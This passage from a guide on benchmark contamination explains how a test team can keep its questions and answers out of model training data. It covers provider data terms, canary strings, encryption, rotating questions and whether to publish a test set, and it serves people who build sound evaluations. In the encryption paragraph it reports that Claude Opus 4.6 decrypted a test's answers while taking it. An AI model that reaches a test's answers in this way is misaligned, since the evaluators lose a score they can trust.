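Testing a hosted model means sending the questions to its provider, whose terms determine what it may do with them. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic promised not to train on what business customers sent through their APIs (the connections that let other programs use a model) unless the customer agreed. OpenAI normally kept such data for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Google made a similar promise for paid use of its Gemini API, but could use material from the free version to improve its products. OpenAI could also train on conversations in the consumer version of ChatGPT unless the user opted out. A tester who pastes 100 questions into a free chat window may therefore be giving the provider training material. A business account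 reduces this risk, and because terms change, it helps to keep a copy of those that applied on the day of the test.

The team can keep the reference answers private if experts mark the replies. But if the team uses a hosted model as a judge, it usually sends the reference answer with every question, which gives the provider the complete test. Running an open model as the judge on the team's own computer avoids this. Switching off web search during the test also helps, because a search can pass the text of a question to another company.

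A team that wants to share its questions has several partial protections. One is to put a marker string, often called a canary, in every file. This is a long random code that developers can search for so they can leave the file out of their training data. It is easy to add, but it works only if developers use it and nobody copies the questions without it. BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, included such a marker, yet OpenAI reported in 2023 that parts of the collection had ended up in GPT-4's training data. The code can also be used to test for leaks, since a model that can recite it has almost certainly trained on a file that contained it.

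The team can also encrypt the file or put it behind a login. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) lists encryption among the standard protections. Encryption keeps out programs that only collect web pages, but it didn't stop Claude Opus 4.6 from decrypting the answers to a test it was taking. A login controls only who gets the first copy. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that people quickly copy new benchmarks to other sites, and that even restricted ones can enter training data indirectly. For example, a developer may train a model on the output of another model that has seen the questions.

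Regularly replacing test material limits the damage from leaks but doesn't prevent them. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) tests models on recently published news, fiction, code and scientific papers. It measures how well a model predicts the text, so nobody has to write questions or answers. It still can't guarantee that the text is new to every model, because developers don't always disclose when their training data ends and older copies of a text may exist. The collection also has to be replaced as it ages.

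Replacement takes much more work when questions are made by hand. If the team in the running example replaced the oldest 25 of its 100 questions every year, no question would stay in use for more than four years. But scores from different years would no longer be directly comparable. The score of a model with a true accuracy of 70% would typically change by about 3 points by chance when the new questions came in. To compare a new model with an old one, the team would have to run the old one again, which may be impossible if its provider has withdrawn it. For calculation questions, the team can save work by changing only the numbers.

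### Publishing part of the set

Humanity's Last Exam has a private set of questions as well as a public one. A model that does much better on the public set may have trained on it. This is another twin-set test, with the advantage that the same people collected both sets in the same way.

A small set has too few questions to detect leakage reliably by comparing scores on published and private questions, unless the gap is large. If the team published 20 of its 100 questions and kept 80 private, it could reliably detect only a gap of at least about 32 points. With 50 questions in each part, the gap would have to be at least 26 points.

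Publishing a sample is still worthwhile because it shows readers what the questions are like. The team should choose the sample at random, since otherwise it may pick its best questions, and should leave the published questions out of later scores. But readers can't infer much from the sample about the quality of the unpublished questions. Even if outside experts found no errors in 20 randomly chosen questions, up to 12 of the other 80 could have wrong reference answers.

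### Should the whole set be public?

People who favour secrecy argue that once a question and its answer are on the web, nobody can remove every copy, and no test can reliably show that a later model wasn't trained on them. A team that spent months writing 100 questions could lose the use of them within a year or two. Landgrebe and Smith, who doubt that rising benchmark scores show general intelligence, want tests that developers can't train on and that the test makers continually renew.

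People who favour openness argue that nobody should have to trust a score they can't check. Outsiders found wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam because its makers had published the answers. With a private set, readers can't see which topics are missing, whether the wording is fair or whether the marking was too generous, and they can't repeat the test. The owner of the set may also have a model to promote. Zarzecki and colleagues also want openness about training data, which they consider a more reliable basis for trust than any statistical test. If developers published their training data, as the K2-Horizon team did, the owners of private questions could look for leaks themselves.

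SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, provides evidence both for and against keeping questions secret. Landgrebe and Smith explain why OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. Models from several companies could reproduce some of the reference solutions, probably because the test and the code it came from were public. But OpenAI could also examine 138 of the problems, and it found serious flaws in 59% of them. On a successor that uses private code, leading models initially scored about 23%, compared with more than 70% on the old test. The new tasks were also longer and harder, so the difference doesn't show how much leaks had raised the old scores.

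Whether a specialist team should keep its questions secret depends mainly on whether it wants to use them again. Publication can't affect the scores of models that have already taken the test. If the team in the running example only wants to claim that its adapted model beats the original, it should publish all 100 questions, the reference answers and both models' replies along with the result. Secrecy would only protect the questions for future use, which the team doesn't plan, and it would prevent readers from checking the claim.

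A team that plans to test new models for years has good reason to keep most of its questions private. It should also keep them from its own developers by having somebody else hold the file. The team can also let independent experts check all the questions under a confidentiality agreement, and publish its test plan and the number of errors the experts found.

The team can also publish a hash of the question file, a short code that a program calculates from the contents and that changes if anyone alters a single character. When the team retires and releases the questions, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that these are the same questions used for the earlier scores.
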